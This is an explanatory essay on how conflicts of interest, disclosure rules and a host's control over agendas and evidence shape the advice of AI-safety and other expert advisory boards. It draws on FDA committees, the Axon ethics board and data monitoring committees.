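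The results for FDA members with ties on both sides weakly suggest that experts who have worked for several AI companies may be less inclined to favour any one of them. But FDA members with ties to competitors were, if anything, too favourable to the product. An adviser who consults for three AI companies might judge fairly between their models and still be reluctant to say that all three should slow down.

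The hardest ties to study are jobs that advisers hope to get. The FDA's form asks about interests that members are negotiating, but a member who only hopes for an offer has nothing to declare. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann got around this problem by looking at where US patent examiners went to work next. They found that examiners had granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Patent examiners decide cases alone and often move to law firms, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a safety board. But the result suggests that the prospect of a job can influence experts before anyone has made them an offer.

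## Does disclosure help?

A host that can't exclude every expert with ties can require its advisers to disclose them. The host can then keep members out of decisions their ties could affect, and outsiders can judge how much to trust the advice. Experiments suggest that people judge this poorly, so disclosure helps most when someone has to act on the information.

### What a disclosure rule has to settle

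Suppose a researcher joins an AI company's advisory board. She consulted for the company two years ago, her brother owns $30,000 of its shares, and she hopes it will hire her. If the board's disclosure rule covers only current jobs and her own shares, she has nothing to declare. If it covers the past four years and members' siblings, she has to declare the consulting and her brother's shares, but neither rule requires her to disclose that she hopes to be hired.

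The rule also needs to specify the sum below which a tie doesn't count, who sees the answers, and what happens when a member declares a tie. Without a consequence, a member could declare a large shareholding and then vote as usual.

The FDA's advisers count as part-time federal employees, and US law makes it a crime for them to take part in a matter that affects their own finances. The law also covers the finances of a spouse, minor child, business partner, employer and anyone the adviser is negotiating a job with. Siblings' finances fall under the FDA's looser rules on the appearance of a conflict.

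Before a meeting, staff work out which companies the decision could affect, including the sponsor's competitors, and members list their interests on the confidential form. Some small holdings, such as up to $15,000 of publicly traded shares in the sponsor, don't count. A member with a larger conflict can sell the shares, recuse themselves or ask for a waiver. To grant a waiver, an official must find that the committee's need for the member outweighs the risk from the conflict. The agency must then publish the type and size of the interest, and its reasons for the waiver, at least 15 days before the meeting.

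The public learns about a member's finances mainly when the FDA has decided to excuse a conflict. The member's financial disclosure form stays confidential, and the law doesn't require the agency to tell the public when it lets someone with the appearance of a conflict take part.

### The coin-jar experiment

The best-known evidence against relying on disclosure comes from an experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Cain's doctoral thesis of the same name describes the experiment in detail. 147 students played either advisers or listeners. The listeners estimated the value of six jars of coins, which they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away. The advisers could examine each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for a listener.

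Listeners earned up to $5 for an accurate estimate and nothing if they were more than $5 out. Some advisers were paid on the same basis. The others had a conflict of interest, because they earned more if the listener guessed too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. In one version of the experiment, listeners saw a note about this conflict in large bold type under the advice.

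The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice to the listener | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Listener's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Listener's pay per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

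Advisers with an undisclosed conflict of interest inflated their advice by about $3 over what they privately believed. When the conflict was disclosed, they inflated it by about $7. Disclosure made listeners more sceptical, but not enough to offset the higher advice. They discounted the advice by about $4 more than listeners whose advisers had no conflict, but the advice they received was almost $8 higher.

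Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. They may have expected listeners to discount the advice and tried to compensate. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had fair warning.

Most people in the experiment underestimated the value of the jars, so the inflated advice moved the average guess almost exactly to the true value. The typical error still grew because individual guesses were more scattered, but a critic could fairly say that listeners had too little information to protect themselves. The drop in their pay also narrowly missed statistical significance.

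Cain's second experiment dealt with this problem by using local house prices, which people could estimate better. It had 261 participants, and each listener kept the same adviser for four rounds, so advisers could build a reputation. Conflicted advisers suggested an average price of $236,137 when the conflict was secret and $255,394 when they had to disclose it in their own handwriting. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,500. This time the listeners discounted the advice significantly, but disclosure affected earnings much as it had in the first experiment.

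People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another test that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a figure 50% too high or too low. Some also saw a warning that the figure came from someone trying to push their estimate in that direction. The warnings made no significant difference.

### When disclosure restrains advisers

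Disclosure had better results in later experiments, three of which Cain and Banker (2020) review in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners got feedback and advisers could form reputations. Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sah found it when advisers worked under a strong professional norm of putting clients first.

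Cain and Banker doubt that these results apply to medicine. In Koch and Schmidt's study, advisers knew the true value within a narrow range, so feedback could expose a liar. In Church and Kuang's, a listener who chose to punish an adviser for bad advice always succeeded. Most real advisers with a conflict believe what they say, and nobody can easily prove them wrong. Cain is defending his own findings, but the argument is good, and it applies even more strongly to AI safety. If a board approves a model that later causes harm, its members can say that the evidence looked reassuring at the time. If it delays a model, nobody may ever learn whether the delay was necessary.

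Reputation doesn't always help, either. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy (2021) repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure could still make bias worse, and that it might be unnecessary if advisers had to compete for clients. Safety board members don't compete for clients, and if they compete at all, it is for the favour of the host that appoints them.

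Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. In *Insinuation Anxiety*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain report four experiments in which people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but worried that rejecting the advice would look like an accusation. This pressure weakens when people can decide out of the adviser's sight. Board members may feel the same pressure when a colleague has just declared a consulting contract, so a board could collect written opinions before the discussion starts.

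The most encouraging experiments let advisers refuse conflicts of interest. Many did so when they would otherwise have had to disclose them, because they preferred to have nothing to declare. A rule that requires publication may therefore help most by discouraging advisers from accepting conflicts. For example, an academic might turn down a $5,000 speaking fee if she knew it would appear beside her name on a board's website.

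Studies of real disclosure laws have found mixed results. Deck and Tracy report that a Massachusetts law on drug companies' payments to doctors reduced prescriptions of several kinds of branded and generic drugs. A similar federal law hardly changed average payments, and fewer doctors received larger sums. In states that made companies' payments public, doctors who had accepted less than $100 got less afterwards, while those who had accepted more than $100 got more. Disclosure may discourage people with little to gain but leave the largest financial ties in place.

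### Payments after the vote

Advisers can't disclose payments they haven't yet received. In 2018 the journal Science used federal payment records to follow 107 doctors who had served on FDA committees and voted on drugs the agency approved between 2008 and 2014. Over nearly four years, 40 of them received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of those drugs or from competitors. Of these, 26 received more than $100,000 and six received more than $1 million.

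Companies would probably have hired many of these specialists anyway, so the figures don't show that anyone sold a vote. A better test would compare later payments to members who voted for a drug with payments to those who voted against it.

The FDA's rules do not prohibit payments that begin after a vote. Even an accurate disclosure form would not have listed a contract that a company first offered six months after the meeting.

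Later rewards can influence advisers even if the company never promises them. Suppose advisers notice that a quarter of members who supported a company's products later got a $100,000 contract from it, compared with a tenth of those who opposed them. Supporting the next product is then worth $15,000 more on average than opposing it, even though the company has offered nothing that a member could declare.

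A cooling-off rule removes this reward by banning the company from paying or employing an adviser for a fixed time after they leave the board. US law already applies a similar rule to auditors. An accounting firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year.

An AI company could promise in each adviser's contract not to hire or pay that person for two years after their term ends, apart from fees already owed. Enforcing this promise against the company would be easier than tracking dozens of former advisers. The rule would have stopped Cuéllar's direct move from Anthropic's trust to the company. It wouldn't stop a competitor from rewarding an adviser, and some experts would decline to serve because they would lose too much work. Nobody has measured how much a cooling-off rule changes safety advice, so the case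 for one rests on advisers' incentive to please a future employer and on the finding that patent examiners favoured theirs.

### AEF-1 and its critics

Evaluators of AI models have started to disclose more about their work than most corporate advisers do. METR (2026) opened its summary of an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 by stating that the agreement was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. Even with this disclosure, readers can't tell how much to discount the result.

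The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to standardise such statements with a standard called AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* page dates to 4 December 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies and tests AI models, founded and chairs the Forum. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes AEF-1 as a set of minimum conditions on an evaluator's access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about methods.

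Under AEF-1, the company under evaluation must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator", and the evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". A checklist covers particular ties, including whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Evaluators must also disclose any stake that a competitor holds in them.

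Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the checklist's questions are full of loopholes. He imagines an evaluator who used to work at an AI company, gave his shares in it to his sister, and takes money from a charity whose donor also invested in the company. During the evaluation, the company offers him a job. None of the checklist's specific questions would reveal any of this.

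Much of the problem is the word "simultaneously" in AEF-1's question, which leaves out past ties. Bak-Coleman points to a former OpenAI employee who contributed to a METR report covering OpenAI, and to a researcher who consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce report covering an OpenAI model. AEF-1 could fix this by asking about a set period of time, as the journal PNAS does when it asks its authors about the previous 48 months.

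Job offers are a more serious gap. One of the evaluators behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR accurately answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites the disclosures section of METR's own report for the talks, so METR disclosed more than the question required. But a reader who saw only the checklist would have missed the conflict, and disclosing the talks didn't remove the evaluator's reason to please a possible employer.

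Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 doesn't expressly forbid control by a competitor. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, a company in which Anthropic had invested in 2025, as one of its embedded evaluators. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but doesn't bar Goodfire from evaluating OpenAI because of it. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A member with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

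The remaining complaints are that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that an evaluator that criticises a company may never get to test its models again. Disclosing this second risk would be nearly useless, because almost every evaluator that depends on a company's permission faces it. Adan and colleagues found a related pattern in twelve African evaluation projects and three international testing exercises. Groups that designed evaluations without controlling the computing, money and model access behind them were at most partly independent.

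The AI Evaluator Forum can reply that its general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts covers ties that the checklist omits. It had also gone beyond AEF-1 before Bak-Coleman wrote. Its letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) called for evaluators to have no other significant business with AI companies, and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Under those conditions, Accenture, which sells Claude to its own clients, should not be evaluating Anthropic. The letter is not binding, however, and it conceded that "far more work will be necessary". Charnock and colleagues suggest writing disclosure duties into the evaluation contract, which would at least let one side enforce them.

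### The UN panel's funders

The United Nations created a panel of 40 scientists in 2025 to assess AI for its member governments. In September 2026 the British newspaper Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies the panel had assessed. The UN then acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, according to *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). Governments could have judged the panel's work better if the UN had disclosed the ties before the newspaper did, though the ties don't show that the panel assessed either company too leniently.

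A member's own disclosure form is a poor way to find indirect financial ties. Suppose a philanthropist owns shares in an AI company and funds the institute where a panel member works. The member may know about the grant but not the shares. To find the connection, the panel's host would have to ask the institute for its main funders and ask those funders what they own. Banning such ties would be harder to justify than requiring their disclosure, since a few donors pay for much of the research on AI's dangers.

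### What to disclose and what to forbid

Disclosure suits ties that are small or have ended, such as a modest consulting fee from three years ago. The member can state the amount, colleagues can ask about it, and the host can keep such members in the minority.

Disclosure is a poor remedy for a tie that will pay more if the host gets the answer it wants. Examples are shares in the host, a current consulting contract and negotiations over a job. If a member declares $500,000 of the company's stock, the other members cannot tell how far it has shifted her judgment, and the coin-jar results suggest that they would correct for it too little. Don Moore, who co-wrote the coin-jar study, argued in Relias Media's *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* that people should try harder to eliminate conflicts instead of only disclosing them. The host should take away such a member's vote, even if it lets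 her join the discussion. Jobs and fees that come later need a cooling-off rule.

To remove an evaluator's fear of losing access, the company would have to give up its power to shut out critics, for example by signing a contract that guarantees access for several years, or a regulator would have to take that power away. A disclosure form can't remove the fear, and neither can a ban on particular people, because their replacements would have it too.

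## Who sets the questions and the timing

A board whose members have no ties to the host can still give the host the advice it wants, because the host usually decides what they discuss. Agenda control is the power to decide which questions go to a board, in what words and when. A host with this power can steer honest, well-informed members without pressuring them.

### Five powers over the agenda

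Suppose an AI company with a good nine-member board is about to release a model that can plan biology experiments. The table shows how the company could get the outcome it wants without trying to change any member's mind.

| Power | What the company could do | Effect on the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to ask | Call the model an "update", which its rules let it release without consulting | The board gives no advice |
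| What to ask | Ask about offensive answers but not about biology | Sincere approval covers the wrong risk |
| In what words | Ask whether anyone has proved the model dangerous | Doubtful members have to answer no |
| When | Ask four days before the launch | Members have no time to check the company's claims |
| Who speaks | Invite the engineers who built the safeguards but not the testers who broke them | Members hear half of the evidence |

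The wording of a question matters most when the evidence is thin. If nobody has tested the model properly, an honest board member would answer no to both "Is there good evidence that it is dangerous?" and "Is there good evidence that it is safe?" The company can ask the first question and announce a unanimous vote in its favour, while a regulator that wanted to block the model could ask the second and get a unanimous vote against it.

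The order of the questions can also decide the result. Suppose a nine-member board must choose between releasing the model now, releasing it to a few customers, and delaying, and its members split into three equal groups. The first group prefers releasing now, then the limited release, then a delay. The second prefers the limited release, then a delay, then releasing now. The third prefers a delay, then releasing now, and ranks the limited release last because they think it would hide problems from outside researchers.

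Six of the nine members prefer a limited release to a delay, six prefer releasing now to a limited release, and six prefer a delay to releasing now. If the chair first puts limited release against delay, limited release wins but then loses to releasing now. If the first vote is between releasing now and delay, delay wins but then loses to limited release. If it is between releasing now and limited release, releasing now wins but then loses to delay. The chair can therefore get any of the three results by choosing the order of the votes. This only happens with certain patterns of disagreement. If each member ranked the options by how close they came to that member's preferred level of caution, the median member's first choice would win in any order.

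### Axon's AI Ethics Board

Axon, which sells Tasers, body cameras and software to police forces, set up its AI Ethics Board in 2018. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes how it worked. The board had 11 members by then, including technologists, lawyers and people with police experience. Axon offered each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of the two annual meetings, and some turned the money down or gave it away.

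The board had unusual control over its agenda. Axon asked the Policing Project, a nonprofit centre at New York University, to staff it and paid $20,000 towards the costs. The centre drafted the agendas, and its director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board. Members also gave advice that Axon hadn't asked for, urging the company to train its employees about bias, which it did, and to treat the communities that police serve as its real customers. Axon had promised in its operating principles to discuss new products with the board "before launching a product that raises ethical concerns".

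Axon's presentations took up so much of its advisory board's early meetings that little time was left for debate. Members once learned about a product shortly before the meeting where they were to discuss it. The board saw no ill intent in this. Axon later began sending material in advance and timing meetings to fit its development schedule.

In an open letter in April 2018, civil rights groups asked the board to review all of Axon's digital products, not just those that used AI, partly because data from ordinary products could be used in later AI ones. The members decided they had neither the time nor the expertise for that and concentrated on AI.

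They had some success. In 2019 they advised against face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to add it. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) also credits the board with Axon's decisions to withdraw a tool for collecting social media data and to support laws on licence plate readers. According to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*, Axon adopted nearly all of the board's ethical recommendations on its first product with automated plate recognition. Most of this credit comes from the board's own members and staff, who can't know what Axon would have done without the board.

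#### The vote on armed drones

In 2021 Axon told the board about ION, a planned Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot and fire remotely. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), a report by former board members, describes more than a year of work on it. With Axon's agreement, the board narrowed the question to a trial of the use it found most persuasive. An ordinary Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so an officer facing an armed person often has to choose between going dangerously close and using a gun. A drone carrying a Taser might let the officer avoid both.

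The members then wrote the safeguards they would want. A supervisor would have to confirm that each use was allowed before the Taser could fire, the drone would film every incident, and police would need approval from elected lawmakers.

In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against the trial, even assuming Axon would adopt every safeguard. The four in favour thought ION could prevent many of the more than 1,000 fatal police shootings in the United States each year. The majority doubted that police forces would follow the rules, because officers rarely bear the consequences of misconduct themselves and forces vary widely in quality.

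The board chose to consider the strongest use with the best safeguards, which made its refusal more informative because other uses would presumably have done worse. But that choice also left the board with no considered opinion on record about anything else.

Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than three weeks after the vote, Axon announced that it was developing Taser-armed drones to station in schools and other public places, with surveillance cameras to guide them. The board had talked briefly about school shootings but had never evaluated that use, and it had not yet had a chance to explain its vote to Axon. Members learned of the announcement only days in advance and begged the company to hold back. All of them, including those who had supported the trial, then agreed on a statement that called the decision "deeply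 regrettable".

Nine of the twelve members of Axon's advisory board resigned on 6 June. They had always known they were only advisers, and Axon had rejected their advice before, but they wrote that this time it had "bypassed" its commitment to consult them. Axon paused the project.

#### Rick Smith's defence

Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, denied that he had ignored the board. "People can have debates and disagree," he said in an interview in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. Axon had published the board's dissent itself, which Smith took as proof that the board was "not a whitewash". He said that Axon had not launched a product and that he wanted to start a public conversation. He regretted that members had left before the company could address their technical questions.

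Smith was right that an advisory board has no veto, and few companies publicise their own advisers' objections. His case for hurrying is weaker. He feared that if he waited six months, people would "focus a lot more on what could go wrong", but a safety board is meant to do that. Friedman pointed out that Axon would need a couple of years to produce anything even on its best timeline, so waiting a few weeks to hear the board would have made little difference to the schedule.

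Axon had not launched a product, so it kept one part of its promise. But the same operating principle also committed it to let the board discuss the pros and cons of any ethically risky technology it was "considering", and a few words about schools hardly met that commitment. A promise to consult the board before any public announcement would have left less room for dispute.

#### What Axon did next

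In September 2022 Axon announced a new Ethics & Equity Advisory Council under Regina Holloway, its vice president for community impact (Axon 2022). According to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board 2020 End of Year Report*, Axon had created that post partly because the old board urged it to pay more attention to communities. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* describes the council as independent but says it sees only a limited number of early-stage products a year. The old board also reviewed only some products, but it largely chose them itself.

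In 2023, The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* reported that Axon had removed the old board's reports from its website. Axon did not directly answer The Markup's question about whether the new council was advising it on armed drones. Axon's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) still mentions the council, which it says advises the company's directors and helps with product reviews.

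Axon has meanwhile built a sizeable drone business. It bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, in July 2023, and told The Markup that it was still exploring a Taser-equipped drone but had none for sale. In 2024 it bought Dedrone, which makes drone-detection equipment. Critical Communications Review (2026) reported that Dedrone's quarterly revenue passed $100 million for the first time in 2026, and that its technology helped protect all eleven US stadiums at that year's football World Cup.

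Axon has also invested in two Ukrainian companies. One makes reconnaissance drones, according to Kyiv Post's *Axon Takes Strategic Stake in Ukrainian Drone Maker Buntar Aerospace* (2026). The other develops AI that military units use to fly drones, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine’s The Fourth Law Secures Investment From Axon to Scale Drone AI*. None of these is the product that the board voted against, and detecting hostile drones may well save lives. But the old board could have asked to examine them if it had still existed.

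Axon has also reopened the question of face recognition, on which the board had its best-known success. In December 2025 it began testing the technology on police body cameras in Edmonton, Canada, with a watch list of about 7,000 people. The Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* reports that Smith called this "early-stage field research" and said the technology had become much more accurate. He may be right, and in 2019 the board had left open whether better accuracy could ever justify its use on body cameras. Friedman wanted Axon to publish its evaluations so that others could check them.

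### Whether to ask: fewer drugs before FDA committees

Axon's decision concerned one product, but a host can also stop consulting its board about most products. Since 2007 US law has required the FDA to send a drug with a new active ingredient to an advisory committee before approving it, or to summarise in the approval letter why it did not. Referrals still fell steeply, and the FDA had referred only about three of the 50 drugs it approved in 2021. Daval and colleagues also found that the number of drug committee meetings of all kinds fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021.

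The explanations are often a stock sentence, such as that the application raised no significant safety or efficacy issues. Agency staff can write that in a minute, while a committee meeting takes months to prepare. A duty to give reasons won't restrain a host much if nobody checks whether the reasons are good.

The FDA can defend some of the decline. Many new drugs have clear trial results, so a unanimous vote from experts would add little, and the pandemic disrupted the agency's work in the last two of those years. But these reasons would justify skipping only the easy cases, and outsiders can't tell whether the agency skipped harder ones too.

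In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said that he wanted to move away from committee meetings on individual drugs. He thought these meetings took a lot of work, and that companies and the agency could better spend the time on broader questions. General discussions have some value, since one good meeting on how to measure the progress of a disease could improve dozens of trials. But they don't produce public advice on whether a particular drug works, which is the advice most likely to embarrass the agency.

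The FDA still held some of these meetings. It planned one for July 2025 on deramiocel, Capricor's heart drug, then cancelled it and turned the drug down without one. In 2026, after Capricor submitted more data, the FDA did ask a committee, which voted against the drug. The agency alone decided each time whether to hold a meeting. It can also convene invited panels outside the committee system, as it did on hormone treatment for menopause.

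### The wording of the question

Committee members sometimes complain that the FDA's wording of a question kept them from saying what they thought. In April 2016 a committee considered eteplirsen, Sarepta's drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. The FDA asked whether a small study that compared treated boys with past patients provided substantial evidence that the drug worked. Seven members voted no, three voted yes and three abstained. One member, the neurologist Bruce Ovbiagele, said that based on all he had heard, the drug worked, but that the question was framed differently. The FDA approved eteplirsen that September.

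The FDA had a good reason for its wording, because "substantial evidence" is the legal standard for approval. If members had voted on whether they believed in the drug, the agency would not have known whether it could lawfully approve it. An AI company usually has no such legal standard to meet, so it can word the question more freely and has less excuse for a narrow one.

The aducanumab meeting in November 2020 shows that the wording of a question doesn't always determine a board's answer. Biogen, the drug's maker, had run two large trials, one that seemed to succeed and one that failed. The FDA asked whether the successful trial, considered without the failed one, provided strong evidence that the drug worked. The question favored the drug, but only one member said yes, while eight said no and two were uncertain. The wording didn't confine members to the successful trial, because they had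 the data on both and could discuss them in public.

The FDA then approved aducanumab on a different basis. It decided that the drug's removal of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, was reasonably likely to help patients. It had not asked the committee about this, and an FDA official had told members at the meeting that the agency was not using amyloid in this way. A host that dislikes a board's answer can therefore base its decision on a question it never asked the board.

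### Who speaks at the meeting

FDA committees hear from the sponsor, agency staff and then members of the public. Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory* summarises a study in which Leah Rand and colleagues analysed 1,481 testimonies by 1,217 people at 161 drug committee meetings between 2015 and 2023. Speakers declared a conflict of interest in 43% of cases, usually because a drug company had paid them or their organisation. The true share may be higher, because the FDA doesn't require speakers to declare conflicts.

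Overall, 82% of the speakers supported approval. Those with a declared conflict were 11% more likely to support it than the rest, but support varied much more by type of speaker. Among patients and relatives with personal experience of the drug, 99% were in favour. Public health advocates who did not represent a particular disease were the only group that mostly withheld support, doing so in 72% of their testimonies.

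Money therefore explains only part of the imbalance. Patients who did well in a trial have a strong reason to travel to a meeting and describe it. Those who died can't come, and people the drug might harm later don't know it yet. An open hearing can therefore be one-sided even if the host is neutral and every speaker is honest. Rand and colleagues did not set out to measure whether testimony affects votes, so the harm may be small.

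An AI company's board could face a similar imbalance. Enthusiastic customers are easy to find, but it is hard to identify the people whom criminals will defraud using a future model. The company can make this worse by choosing which employees speak to the board.

### The order of the votes

FDA committee members used to vote aloud, one after another. Since 2007, they have voted simultaneously, then read out their votes and explained them. The agency made this change because it worried about herding, where people follow earlier voters instead of their own judgment.

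Herding can be reasonable for each person but bad for the group. Suppose 11 members each have a 70% chance of judging a drug correctly on their own, and each wants to vote correctly. If the first two vote yes, a third member who leans towards no should conclude that two opinions probably outweigh one, and vote yes. Everyone after that faces the same calculation, so the last nine votes add no information.

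| | One after another | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the majority is right | 84% | 92% |
| Chance of a unanimous vote | 58% | 2% |
| Chance of a unanimous and wrong vote | 9% | Almost zero |

In this example, sequential voting doubles the risk of a wrong decision, from 8% to 16%, and makes the committee look far more certain than it is. The difference is smaller for a real committee, because members discuss the evidence before they vote. Discussion lets them learn each other's reasons, but they can also start copying each other's views during it.

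The economists Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord analysed FDA votes under the old procedure and concluded that members followed those who voted before them. Philippe Urfalino and Pascaline Costa compared votes before and after the procedure changed and found that unanimity became less common, which also suggests herding. But the FDA tightened its conflict-of-interest rules at about the same time, which changed who was voting, so the new procedure may not explain the whole difference.

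Herding also weakens some of the reassuring research on financial ties. No majority changed when Lurie and colleagues excluded the conflicted members' votes, but all members in that study had voted in sequence. If a conflicted expert voted first and three colleagues followed that lead, removing the expert's vote would still leave the other three.

Simultaneous voting is easy to adopt and harms no legitimate interest of the host. An AI company's board could go further by having members write down a provisional answer before the discussion, which would show how much the discussion changed their views.

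### A committee that the regulator has to consult

The US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants. It has a stronger position than the FDA's committees because the law specifies when it gives advice.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gained its legal role after a dispute in 1956. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, wanted to allow construction of an experimental reactor near Detroit. The committee reported that it did not have enough evidence that the reactor would be safe at that site. The commission issued the permit anyway and declined to publish the report. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the committee by law. The committee must review each application to build or operate a commercial power reactor, and its report becomes part of the public record.

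This means the host does not choose whether to ask. The committee could also take up safety questions on its own initiative, so it did not have to wait for the commission to raise a problem common to many reactors.

In an executive order of 23 May 2025, President Donald Trump told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reduce the staff and functions of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the legal minimum, and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The same order set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. A narrower focus has some merit, since the committee adds little by reviewing a familiar design that the commission's staff have already checked. But somebody has to decide which issues are novel, and a commission under pressure to meet a deadline has a reason to classify few issues that way.

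The president could not abolish the reviews that Congress had required, so every application still has to go to the committee. That requirement did not protect work the committee had chosen for itself.

### Taking the agenda out of the host's hands

An AI company could copy the reactor committee's main advantage by listing events that require it to consult its board. The list might include first using a much more capable model inside the company, releasing that model publicly, removing a safeguard, and selling to a new kind of customer. It should also include any decision to reverse something the company did on the board's advice. Under such a rule, Axon would have had to consult its board about drones in schools, and to go back to a board before testing face recognition.

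Too many triggers would make the advice worse. Suppose a company makes 40 significant changes a year and its board has 12 meeting days of seven hours. The board could spend about two hours on each change if it reviewed all 40, or 14 hours on each if the triggers covered only the six most dangerous. Axon's board had this problem in its first year, when the company tried to tell members everything and left them little time to discuss any of it. The product team shouldn't decide whether a change meets a trigger, because it could call every new model an update.

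A right to raise its own questions protects a board against gaps in the list. Members could choose the subjects for a fixed share of each meeting, such as a quarter. They would also need the right to call witnesses, including employees who disagree with the company's plan. Outside evaluators often lack such a right because they work within a scope agreed with the company.

The simplest protection against slanted wording is to fix the main question in the board's charter, for example "Should the company release this model now, on these terms?" The company could add narrower questions but not replace that one. Members would answer the same question each time, so outsiders could also compare their answers over the years.

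A minimum notice period prevents a company from consulting its board when it is too late to change anything. US law generally requires federal advisory committees to announce meetings 15 days ahead, and a board that has to study test results needs longer. Although 30 days is half the cycle for a company that releases a model every two months, the company could meet that deadline by sending early results while it is still training the model. Axon's board thought this was the best time for advice because design changes are cheaper then. An urgent security fix could go ahead at once if the board reviewed it within two weeks. The notice period should also apply before public announcements, since a chief executive who has publicly promised a product will find it hard to withdraw.

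If these rules exist only in a company's own policy, the company can abandon them as easily as it adopted them. Axon made its promise to consult in operating principles on its website, and the members' only remedy was to resign. A contract with the board could require the company to get the members' consent before changing the triggers, or at least to give several months' public notice.

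## What the board is allowed to see

A board that picks its own questions can still reach the answer the host wants if the host chooses which evidence the board sees. The members may never suspect this, because everything they read could be true.

Suppose an AI company runs ten safety tests on a new model. A safe model passes each test 95% of the time and an unsafe one 70% of the time, and the board initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If the board picks five of the tests at random and the model passed all five, the chance that it is safe rises to 82%. If the company instead picks five tests that the model passed, the chance rises only to 51%, because even an unsafe model nearly always passes at least five out of ten. Board members who don't know how the company chose the tests will still put the chance at 82%, even if they have no financial ties to the company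 and intend to be strict.

A summary can mislead without containing a false statement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which the evaluator METR read, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". An adviser with only the public version would not have known how close to 2 the company thought the speedup was.

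In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but, unlike Anthropic, thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How a data monitoring committee works

Medical researchers use data monitoring committees to keep the company sponsoring a clinical trial from filtering the evidence while the trial runs. The sponsoring company appoints and pays the members, as an AI company does with its advisers, but it gives up control over what the committee sees.

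The FDA issued guidance on clinical trial data monitoring committees in 2006 and published a draft to replace it in February 2024. The guidance is not binding, and US rules require a committee only for some emergency research on patients who can't give consent. Sponsors of large trials usually appoint one anyway.

The sponsor and the committee first agree on a charter, ideally before any patient joins the trial. It sets out who the members are, when they will review the data, who may attend their meetings, and what results would lead them to recommend stopping the trial.

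A statistician who has no other role in the trial gets the list of which patients are taking the drug and which are taking a placebo or another treatment. The patients, their doctors and the sponsor's staff don't have this list, so they can't compare the groups. The statistician compares them for the committee in tables of deaths, side effects and benefits.

Each review starts with an open session, in which the sponsor's staff can talk about recruitment or missing data. They then leave, and the committee and the statistician compare the groups' results in a closed session. Afterwards the committee usually tells the sponsor only whether to continue the trial, change it or stop it. A sponsor that knew more could stop the trial while its drug happened to be ahead, or change what the trial measures.

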